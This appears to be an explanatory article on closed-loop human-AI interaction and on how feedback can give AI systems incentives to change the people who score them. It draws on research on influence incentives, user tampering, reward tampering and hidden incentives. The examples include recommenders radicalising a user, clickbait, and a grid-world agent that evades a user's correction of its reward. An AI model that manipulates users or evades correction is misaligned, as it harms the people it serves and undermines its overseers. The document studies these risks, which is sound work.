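# Closed-loop and open-loop human-AI interaction: when feedback from people gives an AI system an incentive to shape them

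## What open-loop and closed-loop mean when a person is in the loop

Open-loop and closed-loop are terms from control engineering, the field behind machines that hold a steady temperature, speed or flight path. An open-loop system acts without using information about the effects of its earlier actions, while a closed-loop system uses that information to adjust what it does next. AI safety researchers have borrowed the terms for recommender systems, chatbots, software agents and other systems that deal with people. These systems act on people, whose reactions come back as clicks, ratings, replies or corrections. The worry is that if a system's score depends on how people react, changing the people can become a way to raise the score.

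### A boiler on a timer, a boiler on a thermostat

A central-heating boiler on a timer runs for the same two hours however cold the house is. With a thermostat, the boiler turns on when the house is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site of a control textbook, defines systems as closed-loop when they influence one another in a cycle, and open-loop when something interrupts that cycle.

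Feedback lets a controller correct for disturbances without having to model them. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat needs only a thermometer to respond, whereas the timer would need a model of the weather, the walls, the number of guests and everything else that warms or cools a house. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) shows that feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + PC), where P is how strongly the process responds to the controller and C is how strongly the controller responds to an error. If PC is 9, a draught that would have cooled the room by five degrees cools it by half a degree.

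The same fraction can also exceed one, and feedback then amplifies the disturbance it was meant to remove. This can happen because P and C vary with how quickly the disturbance changes, and a delay anywhere in the loop can make a correction arrive after the error has reversed. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, a bather who finds the water too cold adds hot water, gets scalded, and then adds cold. If the bather turns the tap hard enough each time, the temperature swings grow, which engineers call instability. Åström adds that suppressing disturbances at one frequency generally amplifies them at another.

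Then there is the sensor. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop as two equations. The output is O(r − p), where r is the setting, p is the sensor's signal and O is the strength of the response. The signal is in turn p = I(F × output + d), where d is the disturbance and I and F describe the sensor and the surroundings. Solving the two together gives

p = (IFO·r + I·d) / (1 + IFO),

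and when the product IFO is large, p comes out very close to r. So the loop holds the signal at the setting. It holds the room there only as far as the signal tracks the room. Put a lamp under the thermostat and the house goes cold while the reading stays at twenty degrees.

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Fortune (2020) reported that in both 737 MAX crashes, a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. When an AI system gets feedback from people, the equivalent of the sensor is usually a click, a rating or a renewed subscription, and each of these can fail to reflect how well the person is doing.

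### From machines to AI systems and their users

Gordon Worley applies the distinction to AI in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On Worley's account, an open-loop AI executes plans and cannot revise them in response to results. Its designers may make it very good at reaching a goal, but it does no optimising of its own, so an open-loop paperclip machine that makes fewer paperclips than it could will not correct the shortfall. A closed-loop machine can improve if it has circuits that use the feedback. Worley infers that open-loop AI is less likely to threaten human survival, because somebody has to step in to improve it and can apply judgement when they do, and so favours legal limits on closed-loop AI. This inference assumes that the person is outside the loop and judges independently. The safeguard is weaker if the system's outputs also shape that person's judgement.

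*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) models human-AI interaction as a closed-loop dynamical system, a set of quantities that change step by step, with each step depending on the last. These quantities include the state of the world, the person's internal state (their current beliefs and intentions), and the AI's internal state, which for a chatbot can be an encoding of the conversation so far. The person's actions and the AI's outputs together drive changes in all three. An action can be a typed prompt, a thumbs-up or a purchase on another site. The AI can't directly observe the person's beliefs and can at best estimate them from such actions.

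Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, which is harmless in itself. Some turns later, the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Checking each reply on its own would miss this danger, because it comes from the replies and the child's actions together. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a runtime check that looks ahead for such outcomes.

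A person also differs from a heated room in having aims. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a model that drives a robot as controlling its environment, but describes a chatbot's environment as a human who is trying to control the model. This fits ordinary use. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request until the answer fits is running a feedback loop, in which the wanted answer is the thermostat setting and the chatbot is the boiler. That loop may contain smaller control loops, such as the one described in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), where a system generates examples for the user to choose from. So to tell which party is adjusting the other, one has to know what each is trying to bring about, or what its training rewarded, because a diagram of who sends what to whom doesn't show this.

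### Where the distinction gets difficult

Worley concedes that no real system is fully open-loop, because anything in the physical world is exposed to the consequences of its own actions. Engineers get an effectively open-loop system by making it ignore weak or unexpected signals. Even the boiler's timer is part of a slow loop if the householder moves the dial in January. When a commenter asks whether a language model with no memory and a short context counts as open-loop, Worley answers "in a sense, yes", then says that a system is more closed the more information comes back to it and the more extensively it uses that information. This seems right, and it makes "is it closed-loop?" a poor question unless one says which signal is meant.

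Two open-loop systems can also form a closed loop together. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used formulas to price copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics text. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127% of the first one's. Neither formula accounted for its own effect on the competitor, and neither would have looked alarming on its own. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, and it reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed. A chatbot that stores nothing can also be part of a closed loop, because its user remembers yesterday's answer and comes back with a different question.

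A third difficulty is that a system can be open at one level and closed at another. Worley's example is a language model that never modifies itself but uses memory or context to change its behaviour. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) later measured how much this can matter, using customer-service agents whose weights (the numerical parameters set during training) stayed fixed. After each simulated banking conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a short rule into an external store, where it could look the rule up later. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, telling the agent only whether it had done the task correctly raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent also received the right solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the memoryless version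 never solved.

Each task came up four times, so the gains are partly on problems the agent had already met, and the researchers work for a company that builds such memory systems. But they also had each of two models read the notes the other had built, and both did better than they had without memory. What the agents had learned was stored in the notes, so an audit of the weights alone would have found no change.

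Worley raises two other problems. A closed-loop system may look like an open-loop one until it has already gone far towards its target. And an open-loop system still gets better over time, because the people who improve it close the loop. But a closed loop is not by itself a sign of danger. One commenter objects that process plants have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, within fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may move anything.

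One commenter on the post calls a language model whose output simply returns to its input "merely an autoregressive system", meaning that each stretch of text conditions the next. By this commenter's definition, a full closed loop must also evaluate how well the output served some objective and return that evaluation as input. Ordinary chatbots do not necessarily do this.

The commenter is partly right, because a model's own words, fed back before anybody has read them, contain no information about an effect on anyone. But when a chatbot receives the reply "that made it worse" and changes course, the effect of an earlier output has clearly altered a later one. The commenter's rule would exclude this case unless some objective were operating while the chatbot ran. The wider definition, under which later behaviour depends on the observed effects of earlier outputs, includes such cases. Whether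 anything scores the effect, which is the commenter's concern, is then a separate question.

### Policy, reward, horizon, evaluator, overseer

Discussing scoring requires two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its outputs. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which a system chooses its output from what it has observed. *Reward* is the number that training or selection is meant to increase. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's account, a language model is first trained on fixed texts, starting with a vast general corpus and then a smaller set of demonstrations. In the last stage, developers have the model produce its own outputs, give each a reward, and adjust the weights to raise the expected reward. The reward may stand for human preferences or for something a computer can verify, such as whether a program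 passes its tests.

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count toward an action's value during training. With a horizon of one, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is *myopic*. Many systems give later rewards less weight instead of cutting them off at a fixed step. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unasked, uses the standard discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ<sup>t</sup>. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The survey cautions that γ means little unless the reader knows how long a step lasts. Ten steps may be ten messages in an afternoon or ten weekly sessions, and a person can change much more over ten weeks.

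An *evaluator* is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgement becomes the reward. An *overseer* is a person or body that can correct, retrain, restrict or stop the system. One person may be both, like an office manager who rates an AI assistant's drafts and can also cancel the contract, but the roles often fall to different people. If a company trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, a teenager who gives one is an evaluator but has no power to retrain the chatbot. The difference matters because influencing an evaluator changes the reward, while influencing an overseer changes whether anyone intervenes.

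### Signal, carrier and span

These terms let us replace the vague question of whether a system is closed-loop with questions that are easier to answer: what signal about the person comes back to the system, what that signal changes, and over what span of time.

Feedback signals differ in how much they reveal and how easily they mislead, so designers have to decide what each one is evidence of. Tang and colleagues count acceptance, rejection, being ignored, an answer, a correction, an undo and the eventual outcome of the task as signals an assistant can register after it acts. They warn that the acceptance rate alone cannot represent the value of a deployed assistant. Their scoring formula has one term for benefit to the task and another for long-term benefit that the user endorses, and it subtracts penalties for interrupting the user and asking questions. They also keep permissions in a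 separate record that only verified consent can alter, so habitually clicking "accept" does not authorise anything.

What the signal changes, the *carrier* of the feedback, is where accounts of the same product most often diverge. There are four main possibilities.

| Carrier | How feedback alters it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the conversation | The user's reply joins the text from which the model produces its next answer | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out |
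| Stored memory | The system writes a note and retrieves it in a later session | Until someone, or the system, deletes or revises the note |
| Weights | Training on ratings or reactions adjusts the model itself | Until further training |
| Choice of deployed model | Developers compare versions on people's reactions and release the one that does better | Until the next comparison |

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that weight updates and corrections during use are both feedback, and that they differ in which state they act on and how fast that state changes. This is why such different things can share one table. They write a conversation as a<sub>n</sub> = Φ(c<sub>n</sub>) and c<sub>n+1</sub> = ψ(c<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n</sub>). The model Φ turns the context c into an output a, and the world ψ, here the user, turns the output into a new context. Φ stays the same during the conversation, while c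 changes at every turn. Training is a much slower loop around this one, and it changes Φ.

Which loops are closed has changed over time. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) concluded that the language models of the time lacked a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. Kulveit was more precise in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, where he said that a model's outputs do change the world, since people post them and act on them, but that the path from there back into the model's learning was not really closed, or not fast. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* had already listed ways the loop might close, including continuous learning, live internet access, and the training of each new version on newer data.

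By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether developers should close the loop on purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that if a deployed agent receives a reward signal but doesn't keep learning from it, it will "leave performance on the table indefinitely". This is hard to fault as an argument about performance. It applies equally when the reward is a person's approval, where it also supports training on whatever wins approval.

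Span is the time between an output and the effects that count towards its score. Suppose a company trains one tutoring program on the ratings pupils give after each answer, and another on whether pupils renew at the end of the year. Both signals change the weights, but only renewals can reflect effects that build up over months, such as a pupil's growing competence or growing dependence on the tutor. A longer span lets more kinds of effect influence the score, both good and bad, so it is neither safer nor more dangerous in general.

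### Observing an effect and being optimised for it

People tend to conflate two things when they use the phrase "closed loop". A system *observes* an effect when information about the effect reaches its inputs. Training or selection *optimises* a system for an effect when versions that produce more of the effect score better. Either can occur without the other. Everyday examples show this more clearly than AI products, because most AI products mix several cases.

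A printed tide table affects people without responding to them. It changes when people go swimming, sometimes by hours, but no information about the swimmers reaches it, and its publisher doesn't change the listed times to suit them.

A satellite-navigation unit can respond to a driver's behaviour without being optimised to change it. If it announces a left turn and detects that the driver has gone straight on, it works out a new route. The loop is closed because the driver's response to one instruction determines the next. But if the unit's makers tune it only for short journeys on the roads as they are, a version that made drivers more obedient would not be rated higher for doing so.

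A charity's appeal letter is the opposite case. The printed letter cannot detect anything about its reader, but the charity sends out five versions, counts the donations, and the next year prints the one that brought in the most. After ten years of this, the letter may exploit guilt very effectively, though perhaps no one at the charity set out to do that.

A waiter who works for tips can see within seconds whether a joke has gone down well, adjust at the next table, and earn more from whatever puts guests in a generous mood. This does not show that any particular waiter has learned to manipulate guests, because good service also raises tips, and some waiters never discover the other methods or decline to use them. To find out whether a waiter manipulates guests, one would have to watch what the waiter does when flattery and good service call for different actions.

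## When feedback gives a system a reason to change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines precisely when an objective rewards a system for changing the person whose reactions supply its score. The paper builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning.

### A decision problem in which the scorer can change

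An MDP divides time into steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the system picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture, the action might be a movement, and the reward might be the grams of dirt picked up. The system's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over its horizon.

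In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) discuss this model's assumptions: the system can choose its actions freely, the next state doesn't depend on anything before the present one, and the rules by which states change stay the same. They consider these assumptions fairly harmless, since a designer can make the steps as short and the states as detailed as necessary. But they question whether a designer can write down rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the intended task.

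Carroll and colleagues question whether there is a single reward function. The vacuum cleaner's reward for a gram of dirt stays the same over time, but people change their minds. In their example, a woman with health problems asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to forget all that and order fast food, the assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her current preferences.

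The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. An action can now change θ as well as the outside world, so the transition function T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) gives the probability of each new pair of world state s and cognitive state θ, given the old pair and the action a. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), which can evaluate any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

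Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method of learning rewards would produce if applied to that person now. This definition is practical, but the result can reflect hunger, false beliefs and passing moods. Somebody who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and few people would call that a change of values. The framework leaves it to the user to decide which changes should count.

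A natural objection is that one could treat θ as part of the state and go back to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues reply that somebody must still decide which θ scores which step. The obvious choice is to let the person score each step as they are at that moment. With a horizon of H steps, the total is then

U<sub>RT</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

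They call this *real-time reward*, one of eight objectives they compare. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximises something very similar, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

### Influence, measured against doing nothing

People change anyway, so to call a change "influence" one has to compare it with something. Carroll and colleagues compare it with an *inaction policy*, π<sub>noop</sub>, which does nothing at every step. Under inaction the person's cognitive state still follows some course, or one of several courses with different probabilities. A policy π *influences* the person if it alters those probabilities:

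P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, … | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, … | π<sub>noop</sub>).

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy optimal under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's course unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

A system influences people if it affects them, and it has an influence incentive if its objective rewards doing so. These definitions don't cover what a trained system has learned. They also don't require harm, and any difference counts, however small.

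The weak point is the inaction policy, because it is hard to say what doing nothing means for a recommender system. It could mean showing a blank screen, the newest posts first, or whatever other users liked. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks items by votes might do that by default, but they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had made clickbait the default, serving news would have counted as influence. The problem is worse for a chatbot, since staying silent when somebody writes in distress also affects that person. The way a person would have developed without the system is not necessarily good either, since they might have been sliding into a gambling habit.

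Carroll and colleagues answer that the harder it is to define inaction, the more cautious a designer should be about influence. This is reasonable advice but doesn't supply the missing baseline. A claim that a product has an influence incentive is incomplete unless it includes what the product is compared with.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose that an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one for as long as the system keeps showing it to him. If the system stops, he goes back to how he was. Carroll and colleagues give the rewards in full for a second example which they describe as mathematically identical, and for Bob they come to this:

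| Action at this step | Score from Bob as he was | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first exposure at −100. He has changed by the second step, so he scores that exposure and every later one at +100.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
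|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

After two steps, influence has recovered the points it lost but is still 20 points behind inaction. From three steps on it is ahead, and its lead grows by 90 points with each further step. (Two summary tables in the paper's appendix put the threshold earlier, but three is the number stated in the main text and the one that follows from the rewards.) Discounting later rewards does not change this result much. If the interaction never ends, influence earns more than inaction at any discount factor γ above 0.55.

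The result depends on which version of Bob scores each step. If the original Bob scored all three, constant influence would total −300 and inaction +30. Under real-time reward, his objection counts only at the first step, and the changed Bob scores the other two.

One objection is that the totals add scores from two different Bobs as if they shared a scale. Perhaps the original Bob should have scored the first exposure at −1,000, given what it would lead to. Carroll and colleagues discuss this reply and find that it has no natural stopping point, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in turn. They also give a case where the incentive to influence someone comes entirely from treating the scores as if they shared a scale. The original person gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction. Yet over two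 steps, influencing the person once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving them alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, so the system does better by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores.

The second example uses the same numbers as Bob's but is about an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. The trainer can leave her there, which she scores at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Once she is exercising, she has energy, is glad of the nudges and scores them at +100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, although the two problems have the same states, actions and rewards. So a rule based only on these numbers cannot permit influencing Diana and forbid influencing Bob.

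Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that methods for learning rewards will capture everything relevant in practice. Their framework also can't directly express a person's wishes about being changed, because its reward functions rate actions and events, not changes from one cognitive state to another. An influence incentive is therefore not always a fault. A good language tutor has one, since pupils who come to enjoy the language will rate later lessons more highly. A designer who finds such an incentive knows that the objective favours some change in the person, but somebody must still judge whether that change is welcome.

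### Why a long enough horizon tips the balance

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's arithmetic for what they call *2-reward* DR-MDPs. In these, the person has exactly two cognitive states, θ<sub>0</sub> at the start and θ<sub>1</sub> after the influence, and every action has a deterministic outcome. One action, available in a state the system can reach, moves the person from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>1</sub>, and nothing moves them back.

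Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Theorem 1 then runs as follows. If there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) − max r̄(π<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) > ε,

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Here s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, s<sub>1</sub> is the state just after the influence, ε is a fixed positive number, and the maximum is over all policies π<sub>0</sub> that never trigger the change. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then over a long enough run every best policy changes the person.

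The proof builds a policy that takes the shortest route to the place where influence is possible, influences the person, and then does whatever gets the most reward from the changed person. The detour takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. As the run gets longer, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, while the gain per step stays the same. If the detour loses C in total and the changed person yields g more reward per step, influence increases total reward over a run of H steps when gH is greater than C. In Bob's case, g is 90 and C is 200 (the first exposure gives a reward of −100, and later ones give +100), so influence increases total reward once H is above 2.2.

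The theorem's assumptions exclude many cases. Strictly, they exclude Bob, who recovers when the system stops influencing him. The calculation still works for him because the action that keeps him a conspiracy theorist is also the one he then rewards. But where people drift back and the system must give up some reward to keep them changed, the gain from changing them has to exceed that loss, and the theorem does not establish whether it does. People also have more than two ways of seeing things, and attempts to influence them often fail. The model assumes that every action has a certain outcome, so it leaves out the loss from an attempt that drives away half of the users. The incentive may still exist in realistic settings, but it would have to be calculated afresh.

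"Sufficiently long" could also mean ten steps or ten million. If the two long-run averages are equal, the theorem does not apply, and the better choice may keep changing as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence gives a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone gives a small reward at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is better at every odd horizon and worse at every even one.

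### Clickbait, and three effects of the horizon

Short horizons can be less safe, as in the clickbait example, although Theorem 1 might suggest the opposite. In the example, a recommender system can show a trusting user either news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more immediate reward, so a system with a short horizon would choose it, even though it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and reduces later reward.

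Suppose a trusting user is worth 3 when served clickbait and 2 when served news, while a disillusioned user is worth 0 for clickbait and 1 for news. Suppose also that clickbait permanently disillusions a trusting user. At a horizon of one, a myopic system would serve clickbait to every trusting user, because 3 is more than 2. At a horizon of two, starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 1 = 4, while starting with news can earn 2 + 3 = 5 if clickbait follows. A system that plans two steps ahead and replans after each item will therefore serve a trusting user news indefinitely.

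The 5, though, comes from serving news first and clickbait second. If the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to serve news until the last step and then clickbait, because there is no later step where the lost trust would reduce the reward. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version. A longer horizon removes the incentive to serve clickbait at every step except the last.

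Earlier papers had disagreed about the horizon, some recommending myopic systems and others reporting that a longer view removed bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- It brings more kinds of influence within reach. If changing somebody's mind takes ten steps, a system with a horizon of five cannot carry the whole change through during training.
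- It gives influence more time to repay its cost, as with Bob.
- It exposes long-term costs that a shorter horizon hides, as with clickbait.

A single kind of influence can show all three. In one of their constructed cases, the system commits at the start either to influencing the person or to leaving them alone. Leaving them alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence takes two steps, each with a reward of -10, and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. At a horizon of one, the system cannot complete the influence. At horizons from two to five it can, but it earns less than it would by leaving the person alone. Influence earns more at horizons from six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen on, because its declining rewards have erased the lead.

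Changing the horizon over which a system optimizes can replace one kind of influence with another. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They describe a hypothetical system in which a longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but gives the system enough time to benefit from habit-forming recommendations. A designer has to consider each kind of influence separately and estimate roughly how long it takes and when its drawbacks appear.

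### Following the arrows from action to reward

All these calculations need numbers that designers rarely have. *Causal influence diagrams* allow part of the analysis without them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a system's incentives depend on both its goal and its environment, so a diagram of how the two connect can reveal some of those incentives. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward (or "utility"), and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow into a square marks information the system has when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing may causally affect another.

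Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender system this way. One arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another route runs from the posts to the user's opinions and from the opinions to the clicks. To find out whether the system has a reason to use the second route, they imagine splitting the decision's effects. Suppose that the user's opinions become what some post d would make them, while everything else stays as it was. If the expected reward changes, the opinions are worth controlling. In symbols, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

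E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes],

where U is the reward and U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is the reward when d acts through X alone.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. An ice-cream company's pricing software would earn more if it could make the sun shine, but it has no incentive to control the weather because no arrow leads there from its prices. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for counting events that the system could not bring about.

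Saying that a diagram "allows" an incentive means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce it. Another set might not, because an arrow marks a possible effect and the real effect may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn, in the paper on reward tampering, that a diagram can establish that a system has no reason to control something, but never that it has one. This makes the method most useful for checking a proposed repair. Everitt and colleagues consider rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the path through the changed opinions no longer reaches the reward. This repair fails if the predictions include the effects of earlier posts, so the researchers suggest training the model to predict how each post would do if a user saw it on its own.

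A system's actions can also affect its reward through a person who corrects the reward function. The reward-tampering paper contains a small grid world where a software agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake, so the agent can preserve it just by walking around the user. The agent can also step on other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The policy with the highest total reward sets both to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds. The paper's diagram shows that the agent's actions can affect later rewards by changing the reward function, as well as in the intended way, by moving rocks and diamonds.

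A diagram of a recommender system needs to include the user's interests as well as the user's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One clicked out of interest in politics, and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only the recorded clicks cannot explain this difference. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle for the user's hidden interests, with an arrow into it from earlier recommendations and an arrow out of it to later behaviour. This creates a path from recommendation through the person to reward, which exists whether or not the system records what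 the person thinks. The system may learn that changing a user's opinions increases its later reward, a danger they call *user tampering*.

The path test and Carroll and colleagues' definition can give different answers. If an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, no path leads from the person to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But if random behaviour happens to unsettle people, every optimal policy changes them, and Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. They chose the broader definition because they do not trust side effects to be harmless. Their definition is useful for working out whether people will change, and the path test for working out whether changing them is a means to reward. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, neither the path test nor the diagram behind it can rank incentives by strength.

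### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

An influence incentive is a property of the best policies, and training seldom finds the best policy. A system could miss it in Bob's case, because the first exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing and the gain comes only if the system carries on. A learner that shows Bob conspiracy theories once, records −100 and gives up will never come across the +100. Whether it persists depends on how much it experiments, what its training data contain and how well it predicts consequences it has not yet seen. Everitt and colleagues say that such incentives matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them. They add that exploiting them may not require advanced causal reasoning, since systems often become good at something before they understand it.

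Observing a behaviour is not enough to show that the system's reward caused it. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait in recommender systems and flattery by chatbots as consistent with their analysis. But a chatbot might also flatter because it has learned from human writing, much of which is flattering. Showing that the reward is responsible would require changing it and seeing whether the flattery changes too.

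Misjudging the horizon can also lead people to underestimate what training will find. Suppose that a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session. Although the system compares only single videos and does no planning, its prediction covers everything the user goes on to watch, including what the system will recommend next. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on the sessions that its own recommendations produce, each round measures how well the current policy does over a session and then improves on it. Carroll and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning uses the same cycle of evaluation and improvement. With accurate enough predictions and stable enough users, the cycle converges on the policy that is best for the whole session.

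## How a system that never sees its effects can still be selected for them

The predictor on that video site learned from whole sessions, so its data included the later effects of each recommendation. A designer can leave those effects out by scoring each output only on its immediate result and never telling the system how its outputs affected people. But if the designer also runs several copies of the system and keeps those that do best, a copy may survive because of changes it caused in its users, even if it never detects them.

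### Incentives that are present but hidden

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender system that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system becomes more accurate if it learns what its users like, but also if they become easier to predict. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. The mix of users may change, as when a news site runs inflammatory stories and its moderate readers leave. The same readers may also come to want different things, as when seeing a false story makes it more credible to them. Some systems are meant to cause a shift, such as a collision alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts.

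An incentive to behave in some way is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Developers of image classifiers rely on this distinction when they withhold the test images. Memorising those images would raise the score, but a classifier that never trains on them cannot learn to do it, so the incentive is present but hidden.

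The influence incentives that Carroll and colleagues define are present whether or not training reveals them. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, so two companies could use the same reward and end up with systems that treat people differently. Even when the incentive stays hidden, a system can still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer keeping the incentive hidden to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

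### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive. They used *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. In the inner loop, each learner trains as usual. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Because the outer loop copies parameters as well as settings, it can directly select for parameters that improve performance by causing a shift.

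The two tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive it can find. In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and must predict two random numbers at each step, both with mean zero. The second number always has variance 1. The first normally has variance σ², but its variance falls to zero if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number at the previous step.

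The learner is scored on squared error, so its best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now but lowers it by σ² at the next step. If σ² is above 0.25, a learner that always does this has a smaller long-run error than one that predicts both means correctly. The more a learner does this, the more it fails the test, because it is changing the numbers its designers wanted it to predict.

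The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more at the present step, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, one that always cooperates earns 0, and one that alternates averages −1/4. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it ought to defect, and cooperation counts as failure despite its name. Cooperating here means accepting a lower reward now to create conditions that give a higher one later, as a system does when it gives up reward at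 first to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

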